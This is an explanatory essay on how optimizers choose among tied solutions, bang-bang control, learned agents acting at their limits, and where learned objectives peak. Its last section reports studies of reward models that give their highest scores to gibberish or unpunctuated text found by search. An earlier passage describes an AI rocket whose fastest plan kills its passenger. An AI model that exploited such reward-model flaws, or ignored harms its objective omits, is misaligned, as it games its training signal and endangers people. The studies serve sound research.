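Ties in machine learning involve many more solutions. A neural network often has more adjustable numbers, called *weights*, than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. An algorithm's tendency to favor some of these settings without an added penalty is its *implicit bias*.

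Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes w₂ twice as fast as w₁, so from (0, 0) it goes straight to (1, 2), the solution closest to zero. From (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4).

The same thing happens with any number of weights and examples, as long as the predictions are linear in the weights and an exact fit exists. We can write the requirements as Aw = t, where each row of A holds the inputs of one example and t holds the targets.

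1. The gradient of ½‖Aw − t‖² is Aᵀ(Aw − t), which is a combination of the rows of A. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a combination of those rows.
2. With small enough steps, w converges to an exact fit, ŵ. Let w′ be any other exact fit. Then A(w′ − ŵ) = 0, so the difference between the two is perpendicular to every row of A, and hence to ŵ.
3. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖w′‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖w′ − ŵ‖². Every other exact fit is therefore longer than ŵ.

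The same argument shows that gradient descent from any other starting point finds the exact fit nearest to that point. This also happened in the square, where (1, 0.3) is the tied solution nearest to the starting point (0.2, 0.3).

Which solution is "nearest" depends on the parameterization. If the program stores 10w₂ rather than w₂, gradient descent from zero ends at about w₁ = 4.81 and w₂ = 0.096 instead of (1, 2). Both solutions fit the example exactly.

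The starting point can also stop mattering. Suppose a model has to separate two classes of examples with a straight line, and many lines would work. The usual measures of error get closer to zero as the weights grow but never reach it, so the weights grow forever. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that their direction still converges, giving the line that is as far as possible from the closest examples, called the *maximum-margin* solution.

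The closest examples determine where the line ends up because an example's error shrinks exponentially with its distance from the line. Once an example at distance 1 contributes e⁻¹⁰ to the error, one at distance 2 contributes e⁻²⁰, or about 0.005% as much. Almost all of the remaining slope comes from the closest examples, so further training moves the line away from them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues first proved the result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that it holds for any starting point if the steps are small enough.

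### How weight decay, noise and Adam change the choice

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If we add 1% decay to projected gradient ascent in the square, y falls from 0.3 to 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.002 after 500, while x still reaches 1. The starting value of y matters less with each step, and the solution approaches the corner where x is 1 and y is 0. With ordinary gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the objective, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) shows.

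Noise matters because most training estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. Random errors in these estimates dislodge the weights more easily from a narrow valley in the model's error than from a wide one. Suppose a model fits whenever w₁w₂ = 1, and its error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) fit perfectly, but the total curvature of the error is about 50 times greater at the second, so noise would tend to favor the first. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves a preference for flatter solutions, but it assumes the noise has a particular structure and approximates training as a continuous process.

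*Adam*, a popular training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's slope. In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁, and the division cancels this difference. Starting from zero, both weights grow equally until they reach 5/3. This is the exact fit whose largest weight is smallest, whereas gradient descent found the one closest to zero.

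Adam can behave similarly when it separates two classes, depending on how many examples it uses at each step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam maximizes the margin relative to the largest weight when it uses all the examples at every step. When it instead uses one example at a time, it reaches the same solution as gradient descent on a family of specially constructed datasets.

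How the step size changes during training also affects which solution the optimizer reaches. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies networks with several layers whose output is linear in the input. If the steps shrink quickly, Adam maximizes the margin relative to the largest weight. If the steps stay constant and the network has at least three layers, no fixed measure of margin describes what Adam does, and changing only the initial weights can change the final direction. The proof uses a smoothed version of Adam without its small stabilizing constant, so it describes real training only approximately.

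*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that, near a set of tied solutions, Adam tends to reduce the sum of the square roots of the curvatures, which can lead it to different solutions from ordinary noisy gradient descent. Adding weight decay can change the solution again. *Cautious Weight Decay* suggests that AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, solves a problem in which no weight can exceed 1/λ in size, where λ is the strength of the decay, but it does not prove that AdamW converges.

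These differences also affect what a network retains and how it represents data. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to read handwritten digits in three successive tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared gradient descent and AdamW with Shampoo, an algorithm that takes account of how weights affect one another. From the same starting weights, Shampoo produced networks that forgot less of the earlier tasks and represented the images in fewer dimensions. They argue that designers should choose an algorithm for the kind of solution it finds as well as for its speed.

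### Models that tie on one test and differ on another

Most people who train a model never see a tie, because they train it once and get one answer. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for ties by training the same model many times. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data.

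Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, the case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.2 a day with a ten-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.1 a day, and so does a rate of 1.1 with a one-day period. But the first pair of values leads to about 15% of the population being infected at the peak, compared with about 0.4% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their initial guess for the infectious period.

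They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

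They ran the initial training of the language model BERT five times, then trained 20 versions further from each result, for 100 versions in total. All of them judged the similarity of sentences about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the versions differed in how closely their associations of occupations with men or women matched the actual share of women in each occupation, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7.

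The evidence from a model for diagnosing skin conditions is weaker. Its ten versions varied in accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain most of this variation. Ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease varied more clearly when tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

The omitted qualities of these models mostly scattered around an average, whereas Russell's claim would lead us to expect them at their limits. We should expect this scatter when the objective doesn't push in either direction.

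*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) later showed that the seeds have little effect on what training does measure. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small image network, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points on the test set. Nearly all of this difference was luck with the particular test images, since the copies that did best on one half of the test set were barely better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated the true standard deviation at only 0.033 points. For 1,000 copies of a network trained on photographs, the estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches.

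Later work on language models has found both stability and large differences between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 runs, ten for each of five model sizes, and found that training was highly consistent apart from a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models with different seeds first become more alike and then diverge. Only the larger models grow more alike again later in training.

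Models that make similar predictions can still differ in how well they generalize after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models finished this first stage with errors within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then taught them to calculate angles using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. When a question mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest first-stage error, only two were among the 15 that did well on mixed questions, so selecting models by that error would hardly have helped.

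They traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation raised their accuracy on mixed questions to about 28%, but training them to copy its outputs didn't help.

### Detecting a tie and settling it

A tie can be measured by holding the objective at its best value and finding the smallest and largest possible y, which are 0 and 1 in the square. If these values differ and the optimizer has returned one of them, the extreme comes from the algorithm or its starting point. The designers can then change y without lowering the objective, which they couldn't do if V fell throughout as y grew. This calculation is usually impractical for a neural network, but retraining it with several seeds gives a rough idea of the range.

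Designers can also break the tie themselves by adding a small penalty. If we subtract (ε/2)(x² + y²) from the objective in the square, the only solution is (1, 0) for any ε above zero and up to 1. At ε = 2, the penalty is too strong and x falls to 0.5. In *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs*, Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025) study how a small enough penalty selects among tied solutions without making the original objective any worse. They note that finding the exact threshold requires solving the original problem first. *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs* (2024) confirms that a squared penalty in a linear problem selects the tied solution closest to zero, so the choice of default matters here too.

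A tiny penalty can also break the tie, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose each unit of y reduces the objective by a millionth of a point. The only exact solution is now (1, 0), but not every program will find it. The log-barrier method leaves y near 0.5 until r is close to a millionth, and brings it down to about 0.01 when r is a hundred-millionth. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 gets x to its limit in two steps but needs 600,000 to bring y from 0.3 to zero, so a program that stops early will return y almost unchanged.

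Effort that the model leaves out may also break the tie. If the dam operator has to walk to a second gate to release the water that the crops don't need, the operator will probably leave that gate shut.

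## Controlling a system over time with limited actuators

A driver chooses an acceleration at every moment of a trip, unlike the dam operator, who sets the gates once. Each of the driver's choices affects what is possible later. *Optimal control* deals with problems like this. They have a *state* that changes over time, such as a car's position and speed, and a *control* that the optimizer sets within limits, such as the car's acceleration. The limits usually come from the *actuators*, which are the motors, brakes and valves that carry out the control. The objective adds up a score or penalty over the whole period.

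In many of these problems, the best control is always at one limit or the other and switches abruptly between them. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*.

### Pontryagin's maximum principle

In the 1950s, two Soviet Air Force engineers asked the mathematician Lev Pontryagin's seminar in Moscow how to find an aircraft's fastest trajectory. Their model had five differential equations and three controls. According to *How to mathematically optimize drug regimens using optimal control*, Pontryagin couldn't solve the problem, but reportedly found the main idea for a general method during three nights of insomnia.

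The method puts a price on the state. Suppose the state s changes at a rate f(s, u), where u is the control, and the objective gains r(s, u) per second. The *costate* p is the amount by which the rest of the objective would improve if s were slightly larger at that moment, so it is a shadow price that changes over time. The *Hamiltonian* adds the immediate gain to the value of the change in the state:

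H = r(s, u) + p × f(s, u)

Under Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best control makes H as large as the limits allow at every moment. The costate changes at the rate −∂H/∂s. As with the KKT conditions, a plan can meet these conditions without being optimal.

In many physical systems, the state's rate of change is linear in the control. For example, doubling the force on a car doubles the acceleration it produces. If the objective is also linear in the control, or ignores it, then

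H = (terms without u) + φu

where φ is the *switching function*. When φ is positive, the best control is at its upper limit, and when φ is negative, it is at its lower limit. The principle leaves u undetermined only when φ is zero. This is the vertex theorem for linear problems, applied to a new one-variable problem at every moment.

The control can stay at its limits even if the objective includes it. In an example from *Implementation and acceleration of optimal control for systems biology*, the control ranges from 0 to 2, and the objective penalizes each unit of it by b. The switching function is p − b, where p is the marginal value of the state, so the control is 2 when p is above b and 0 when p is below b. Changing b changes when the control switches, but doesn't produce a value in between.

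### The fastest trip over 100 meters

Suppose a car has to travel 100 meters as fast as possible, starting and ending at rest. Its acceleration a can be anything from −3 to 3 meters per second squared (m/s²). Each second scores −1, the position changes at the rate v, which is the speed, and the speed changes at the rate a. The Hamiltonian is therefore

H = −1 + pv + qa

where p is the price of position and q is the price of speed. Position doesn't appear in H, so p is constant. The price of speed changes at the rate −p, so its graph is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. The car accelerates as hard as it can until q reaches zero, then brakes as hard as it can.

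To end at rest, the car has to brake for as long as it accelerated. Each half of the trip covers 50 meters and takes 5.77 seconds, so the whole trip takes 11.5 seconds and the top speed is 17.3 meters per second (m/s).

At the start, q is 1/3 because an extra meter per second of speed would save a third of a second. At the end, q is −1/3 because the car would need a third of a second longer to lose the extra speed.

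The objective omits the passenger's comfort, and the car's acceleration is at a limit throughout the trip. If the car could accelerate and brake at no more than y m/s², the fastest trip would take 20/√y seconds, so raising y always allows a faster trip. But the average acceleration over the trip is zero, the middle of its range, because the car starts and ends at rest.

The result also depends on the requirement to stop. Without it, the car would never brake and would pass the 100-meter mark after 8.2 seconds at 24.5 m/s.

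The same reasoning applies to Russell's trip to the airport and to a similar trip in a forum post, but these trips are long enough for speed to reach a limit too. At 3 m/s², a car needs about 1.1 kilometers to reach the 180 miles per hour in Russell's version. At top speed its acceleration is zero, so the passenger is comfortable again until braking starts.

*Goal completion*, a companion to that forum post, describes a rocket that moves along a line of squares toward a space station, where it has to stop. Each turn, an AI chooses a whole-number acceleration from −3 to 3, and its only instruction is to arrive as soon as possible. An acceleration of 3 in either direction kills the passenger, and 2 is uncomfortable. If the station is 300 squares away, the fastest trip uses the fatal acceleration and takes 20 turns, while a trip that never accelerates by more than 1 takes 35.

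Suppose dice hang in the rocket's windshield and will fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. The AI's instructions also leave out the dice, but the dice stay in place because overshooting would waste time, so the AI avoids it.

The post also gives a "true" reward that subtracts 1,000 points for the passenger's death and one point per turn. As the post notes, even this reward fails if the station is far enough away. Beyond about 1.4 million squares, killing the passenger saves more than 1,000 turns.

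### Charging for acceleration

The car behaves differently if it has a fixed 15 seconds for the trip and the objective is to minimize the total squared acceleration. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = −a² + pv + qa

For a given q, this is largest at a = q/2, as long as that is within the limits. Since q still follows a straight line, so does the acceleration, which falls from 2.67 to −2.67 m/s² without reaching either limit. The ride still starts with a jolt because this objective penalizes acceleration but not sudden changes in it.

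If the objective is instead to minimize the total absolute value of the acceleration, the car accelerates at its limit for 2.7 seconds, coasts for 9.6 seconds and brakes at its limit for 2.7 seconds. Engineers call this *bang-off-bang* control.

| What the car minimizes | Trip time | Top speed | Acceleration in m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11.5 s | 17.3 m/s | 3, then −3 |
| Time, with a speed limit of 10 m/s | 13.3 s | 10 m/s | 3, then 0, then −3 |
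| Total size of acceleration in 15 s | 15 s | 8.1 m/s | 3, then 0, then −3 |
| Total squared acceleration in 15 s | 15 s | 10 m/s | Falls steadily from 2.67 to −2.67 |

Even with a squared penalty, the car can reach its limits. If the deadline is shorter than 14.1 seconds, the straight line would have to start above 3, so the car spends the beginning and end of the trip at its limits. With a deadline of 11.5 seconds, it has to be at a limit the whole time.

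The same is true if the trip time isn't fixed but the objective penalizes acceleration. Minimizing the time plus 0.14 times the total squared acceleration gives the 15-second trip in the table. With any weight below 1/9, the car reaches its acceleration limits.

The squared term also has to contain the control. If the objective is instead to minimize the total squared distance from the destination, H is still linear in the acceleration, so the acceleration is always at one of its limits until the car stops.

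### When the switching function stays at zero

If the switching function only passes through zero, as q does, the control switches from one limit to the other. If the function stays at zero for a while, that part of the solution is called a *singular arc*. There the principle doesn't directly determine the control, and the best value can be between the limits.

Suppose a lake can hold up to 10 tons of fish, and a stock of y tons grows by y(10 − y)/10 tons a year. A fleet can catch up to 5 tons a year, and the objective is to maximize its total catch, u tons a year, over 20 years. The objective omits the stock. The Hamiltonian is

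H = u + p[y(10 − y)/10 − u]

The switching function is 1 − p, the value of a ton of fish caught minus its value left in the lake. The fleet should catch as much as it can when this is positive and stop fishing when it is negative. On a singular arc the two values are equal, so p stays at 1. By the costate equation, p can stay at 1 only if y = 5, where the stock grows fastest. The fleet keeps the stock there by catching the 2.5 tons that grow each year, which is half its maximum catch.

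If the lake starts full, the best plan is to fish at full capacity for 1.6 years, which brings the stock down to 5 tons, and then catch 2.5 tons a year for about 17 years. For the last 1.6 years, the fleet fishes at full capacity again and empties the lake, because fish left after year 20 have no value in the objective. The stock, which is the omitted variable, therefore stays in the middle of its range for most of the period but ends at zero.

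An examiner should check what happens at the deadline. If the fleet made a new 20-year plan every year and carried out only the first year of each plan, it would keep the stock at 5 tons indefinitely.

Singular arcs can't occur in a minimum-time problem with a single control if the system is linear, its equations don't change over time, and the control can steer it from any state to any other. The car meets these conditions.

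### Chattering, wear and windup

Bang-bang control is hard to carry out exactly. The lecture notes *Time-optimal control* simulate a problem like the car's, with acceleration limits of −1 and 1, for which the theory allows at most one switch. In the simulation, the control switches after about 2.2 seconds, as it should, but near 3.5 seconds it starts switching back and forth very fast, which is called *chattering*. As the system approaches its target, tiny errors put it on the wrong side of the point where it should switch, and each correction puts it on the other side.

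If a car could only accelerate or brake at 3 m/s², and chose between them ten times a second, its speed would change by 0.3 m/s each time, so it could never stay still. A thermostat avoids rapid switching by turning the heating on at, say, 19°C and off at 21°C, but the temperature then drifts between the two.

Sometimes rapid switching is optimal. In Fuller's problem, the version of the car problem that minimizes squared distance, the best plan switches infinitely many times before the car stops, at shorter and shorter intervals, so no real engine could follow it.

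Frequent switching also causes harms that a minimum-time objective omits. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists faster wear, danger to the hardware and higher energy use among them. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) adds that frequent switching can annoy users and, in severe cases, endanger them.

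An actuator can also stay at its limit without any optimization. Many controllers add up past errors to correct a small error that persists. Suppose a car's cruise control is set to 20 m/s, but the car can manage only 18 m/s up a steep hill at full throttle. After a minute, the controller has accumulated an error of 120 meters. Once the road is flat, it keeps the car above 20 m/s until the car has made up those 120 meters, which takes 30 seconds at 24 m/s. Engineers call this *integrator windup*, and a common remedy is to stop adding up errors while the actuator is at its limit.

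### Trained agents that act at their limits

Many modern controllers come from reinforcement learning, which doesn't compute costates. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy usually draws each action from a bell curve, so it could easily produce moderate actions. Yet researchers have noticed that trained policies often produce actions near the limits.

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested how much the moderate actions mattered. They replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip for each motor, so the policy could apply only full force in one direction or the other. They tried this with four training algorithms on eight simulated tasks: two in which a cart swings a pole upright, two running tasks (a cheetah and a four-legged robot), three walking tasks (a dog, a humanoid and a two-legged walker),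 and one in which a finger spins an object.

The restricted policies generally did about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies also used extreme actions much of the time, especially for the finger, the walker and the four-legged robot. Both results are consistent with Pontryagin's principle, since six of the eight tasks did not penalize force.

One of the two tasks that penalized force was a version of the cart problem. The restricted policy swung the pole up and balanced it, but it couldn't apply a gentle force, so it kept incurring the penalty for full force after the pole was upright. The ordinary policy used extreme forces for the swing and forces near zero for balancing.

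Changing the simulated bodies' mass or friction, or making the sensors less reliable, affected both kinds of policy about equally. Seyde and colleagues suggest this is because a body's own dynamics smooth out abrupt changes in force. They didn't recommend bang-bang control for real robots, where energy and maintenance matter.

*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) builds on this result by adding finer actions only where the agent's estimates suggest they would help.

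The 2021 experiments show that extreme actions are often good enough for these tasks, but not that the tasks require them. Later results suggest that the training method is often responsible for extreme actions. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a task in which a humanoid moves through a maze, 0.7% of one method's actions and 92% of another's were beyond 95% of the limit.

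He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, identified one cause of extreme commands. They trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, and 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. Changing how the muscles responded to commands made almost no difference. They then looked at the *entropy bonus*, a reward for randomness that encourages a policy to explore.

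Programs often calculate this bonus from the policy's raw outputs, before squeezing them into the allowed range. The bonus then rewards a wider spread but doesn't discourage the policy from centering its raw outputs far beyond the limits. If the program calculates the bonus from the final actions instead, a policy that does this loses most of the bonus, because nearly all its actions end up at the same limit.

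He and colleagues compared the two versions by training each three times under otherwise identical conditions. With the bonus on raw outputs, 71% of commands were near a limit, compared with 30% with no bonus and 19% with the bonus on final actions. The version with the most commands near a limit also earned the lowest reward, so the task can't have required such extreme commands.

They found the same order when they trained a simulated dog to stand. Adding a simple penalty on commands far from the center reduced the share of commands near a limit from 24% to 0.2%. The average reward rose slightly, though by less than the variation between runs, so extreme and moderate commands earn nearly the same reward on this task. Anyone who finds a trained agent at its limits can run the same test by retraining it with a small penalty. If the reward hardly changes, the objective isn't keeping the agent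 there.

Even when the best control is at a limit, pushing an agent toward its limits may not help. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) modified a popular training algorithm to do this. On a simple bang-bang problem, the agent chose extreme actions more often but earned less reward. The unmodified agent could already reach the limits, and the paper argues that the hard part is knowing when to switch between them. If the car on its 100-meter trip brakes a tenth of a second late, it stops 3.5 meters past its target.

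### Training for smoother control

Reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid changes in its actions to earn more reward, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026). Developers of legged robots usually subtract a penalty for these changes from the reward and have to tune the penalty's strength by hand.

*Athena-WBC* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to follow reference motions, found that penalties of this kind limited tracking accuracy. But without them, the control signal contained more rapid variation in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips. The paper concludes that training for accuracy alone doesn't produce control suitable for a real robot.

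Ahn and colleagues reduced this conflict by starting the penalty at zero and increasing it steadily during training, so the policy can learn to do the task before it learns to do it smoothly. Across five simulated tasks and two training algorithms, the gradual penalty reduced a measure of rapid oscillation by 63% on average. On the three walking and hopping tasks, it was the only smoothing method tested that never lowered the average reward. In one case, applying the full penalty from the start lowered a four-legged agent's reward from 3,656 to 2,572, while the gradual penalty raised it to 4,251.

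They also tested policies on a real robot arm that had to hold its hand within 10 centimeters of a target for one second. The policy trained with the gradual penalty succeeded in 72% of trials. An ordinary policy succeeded in 8%, because the arm swung back and forth too much to stay near the target. The ordinary policy had succeeded every time in simulation, so its score there did not show that oscillation would be a problem.

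## Locating the maximum of an objective learned by a neural network

A person wrote the objectives for the dam, the car and the robot arm. When people can't write down what they want, they can rate examples, train a neural network to predict the ratings, and use its prediction as the objective. An optimizer may find the highest prediction at an input unlike anything people rated, where the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates from its training data.

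### Flat regions and kinks

The easiest networks to analyze consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. It then outputs relu(z), the larger of z and 0.

As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is linear apart from a constant. The first layer's units switch on or off at straight boundaries, which cut the input space into pieces. Within each piece, the second layer's inputs are also linear, so its units cut the piece along more straight boundaries. A finite network therefore divides the space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is linear on each.

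These regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, a ray (a line that starts at one point and goes on forever) eventually enters one that it never leaves. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for rays from the origin. In that final region, the output along the ray rises at a constant rate, falls at a constant rate or stays the same.

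If every input has a lower and an upper limit, the vertex theorem for linear problems applies to each region, so the network reaches its maximum at a vertex of some region. At such a vertex, each input may be at one of its limits or at a kink, where a unit switches on. Kinks can lie anywhere, including in the middle of the data.

### A slope that the data never tested

Suppose office workers rate their comfort, and a network learns to predict the ratings. Let x be the temperature in degrees above 20°C, from −10 to 10. Let y be the power of a ventilation fan, from −100 (full power outward) to 100 (full power inward). The fan was off or barely running whenever anyone gave a rating, so y was always close to zero. The network learns

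r = 1 − relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1) + 0.1 relu(y)

The terms in x are right. People are comfortable within a degree of 20°C, and each further degree lowers their rating by a point. The last term is an accident, but at y = 0.1 it adds only 0.01 points, so a test on more ratings of the same kind would hardly detect it.

The three units divide the range of inputs into six regions with twelve vertices between them.

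| Fan power, y | Score at x = −10 or 10 | Score at x = −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −8 | 1 |
| 0 | −8 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 11 |

The score reaches its maximum of 11 when the fan blows inward at full power and the temperature is anywhere within a degree of 20°C. A controller that maximizes this score will keep the office at a pleasant temperature but make it very windy.

The slope of 0.1 can be left over from before training. Gradient descent changes the weight on an input in proportion to the size of that input. If y is exactly zero in every training example, the weight on y keeps its random starting value. Weight decay would shrink it, but unless it reached zero the controller would still turn the fan to full power.

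Strictly speaking, y is a named variable in this objective, with a weight that nobody chose, so it goes to an extreme even though it shares no constraint with x. Checking only for shared resources would miss this, but the best reachable value for each y, V(y) = 1 + 0.1 relu(y), shows it.

If the last term were −0.1 relu(y) − 0.1 relu(−y), the score would fall in both directions from y = 0, and the maximum would be 1, with the fan off. This network and the first fit the ratings near y = 0 almost equally well. If the score is as likely to rise as to fall in each direction, there is a one-in-four chance that it falls in both. With ten untested inputs like this, the chance that all ten have their best value within the range of the data is about one in a million.

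A few ratings of the fan at full power would help. If people scored it zero in both directions, the network could fit their ratings with a slope of −0.01 on each side, which is enough to keep the fan off. If they didn't mind the fan, the slope would be zero and every fan setting would tie.

### How networks extend their data

Hein and colleagues studied networks that classify inputs by giving each class a score and turning the scores into probabilities. Along a ray, each score eventually changes at a constant rate, so the class whose score rises fastest ends up with the highest score. If there are two classes with equal scores and one gains 0.1 points on the other per unit of distance, it leads by 10 points after 100 units, and the network assigns it a probability of 99.995%.

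Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost every direction, moving far enough from the origin brings the network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as you like. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, a mild condition, and that inputs can grow without limit. They point out that it therefore doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness.

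The result depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also analyzed networks built from bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can stop a network's confidence from approaching 100% far from the data.

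A ray's last linear region could begin very far from the data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that in practice ReLU networks become almost linear as soon as they leave the range of the data. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with a squared-error objective, assuming infinite width and infinitely small training steps. The slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Their experiments showed the same behavior in finite networks of various depths and widths.

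Such a network can represent a peak inside its data and continue downward on both sides, so its maximum stays in the right place. It can misplace the maximum when the data stop before the peak, as they did for the dam operator who had left only one to four units of water beside the waterwheel. A network trained on data from those days that continued at the final slope of about 0.2 would predict 3.6 units for the fields when the river has all ten, but the fields would actually get nothing.

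Even when the true function is linear, a network may predict it incorrectly outside the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough examples in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout the training data, as the fan nearly was, or when some inputs only took values on one side of zero. They suggest that such gaps in the data are one reason misleading correlations do harm. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, the photographs lack the combinations that would let the network tell the two apart.

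More recently, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found less extreme behavior when they tested networks on unfamiliar images and product reviews from eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, predictions generally moved toward a constant, roughly the one that would give the lowest average loss on the training data. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs matched the weights poorly, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the networks' constant terms, such as biases, dominated the output.

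An optimizer doesn't choose typical unfamiliar inputs, though. When Kang and colleagues tested a network on images of digits that an algorithm had altered to cause errors, the signal grew instead, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened without optimization when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. An optimizer searching for the oldest-looking face might therefore add speckles.

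### What normalization changes

Many modern networks contain *layer normalization*, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling a very large input then makes almost no difference to what the next layer receives. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output within a finite bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to expected outputs that grow without limit. They assume infinite width, as Xu and colleagues do, and average over random starting weights. In their tests, the outputs of small networks continued in a straight line without normalization but soon leveled off with it.

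The theorem extends to most of the smooth activation functions that have replaced ReLUs in many networks, but it depends on how training works. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some normalized networks fit the data perfectly and still have unlimited outputs, so normalization guarantees limited outputs only if gradient descent avoids such networks.

A bound on the output also doesn't determine where the maximum is. If the comfort score leveled off at 3 as the fan sped up, it would still be higher at full power than anywhere in the data.

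### Where reward models give their highest scores

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's responses, usually trained on pairs of responses that people have compared. Recent reward models built on the Llama and Qwen language models don't have flat regions. Their layers multiply one function of the input by another, so the output could grow faster than linearly if the models didn't normalize, but they do. Their inputs are also text.

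Text has no rays to infinity because it consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. There are finitely many responses up to a given length, so one of them must have the highest score. But with a list of 128,000 tokens, the number of responses 2,048 tokens long has more than 10,000 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the training data can test the learned objective on only a tiny share. In text, the objective is untested on unusual combinations of tokens rather than on large values of some input.

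When responses are very short, researchers can score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. In two models from the same developer, the maximum was a reasonable answer, though the models disagreed about which one. One ranked words like "love" and "wonder" highest, while the other put "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom.

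Longer responses give very different results. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for strings that would score highly on a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. The gibberish from the most successful search averaged 43.8, and all 800 strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The maximum score must be at least as high as these, so it probably belongs to gibberish too.

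Distance from the data can't fully explain the high scores, because random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5. A second reward model showed the same pattern. This fits what Kang and colleagues found with images, since most strange inputs get unremarkable scores but a search can find exceptions. Length also mattered, as in one set of strings where the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 and all 2,048 scored more than 30.

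Language models in training may never reach such strings, because they start from sensible text and change gradually. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with a deliberate search for bad responses that a reward model scores highly. Even when continued for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, ordinary training produced such responses for only about 8% of test prompts, while the deliberate search found them for all of the prompts. The search also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

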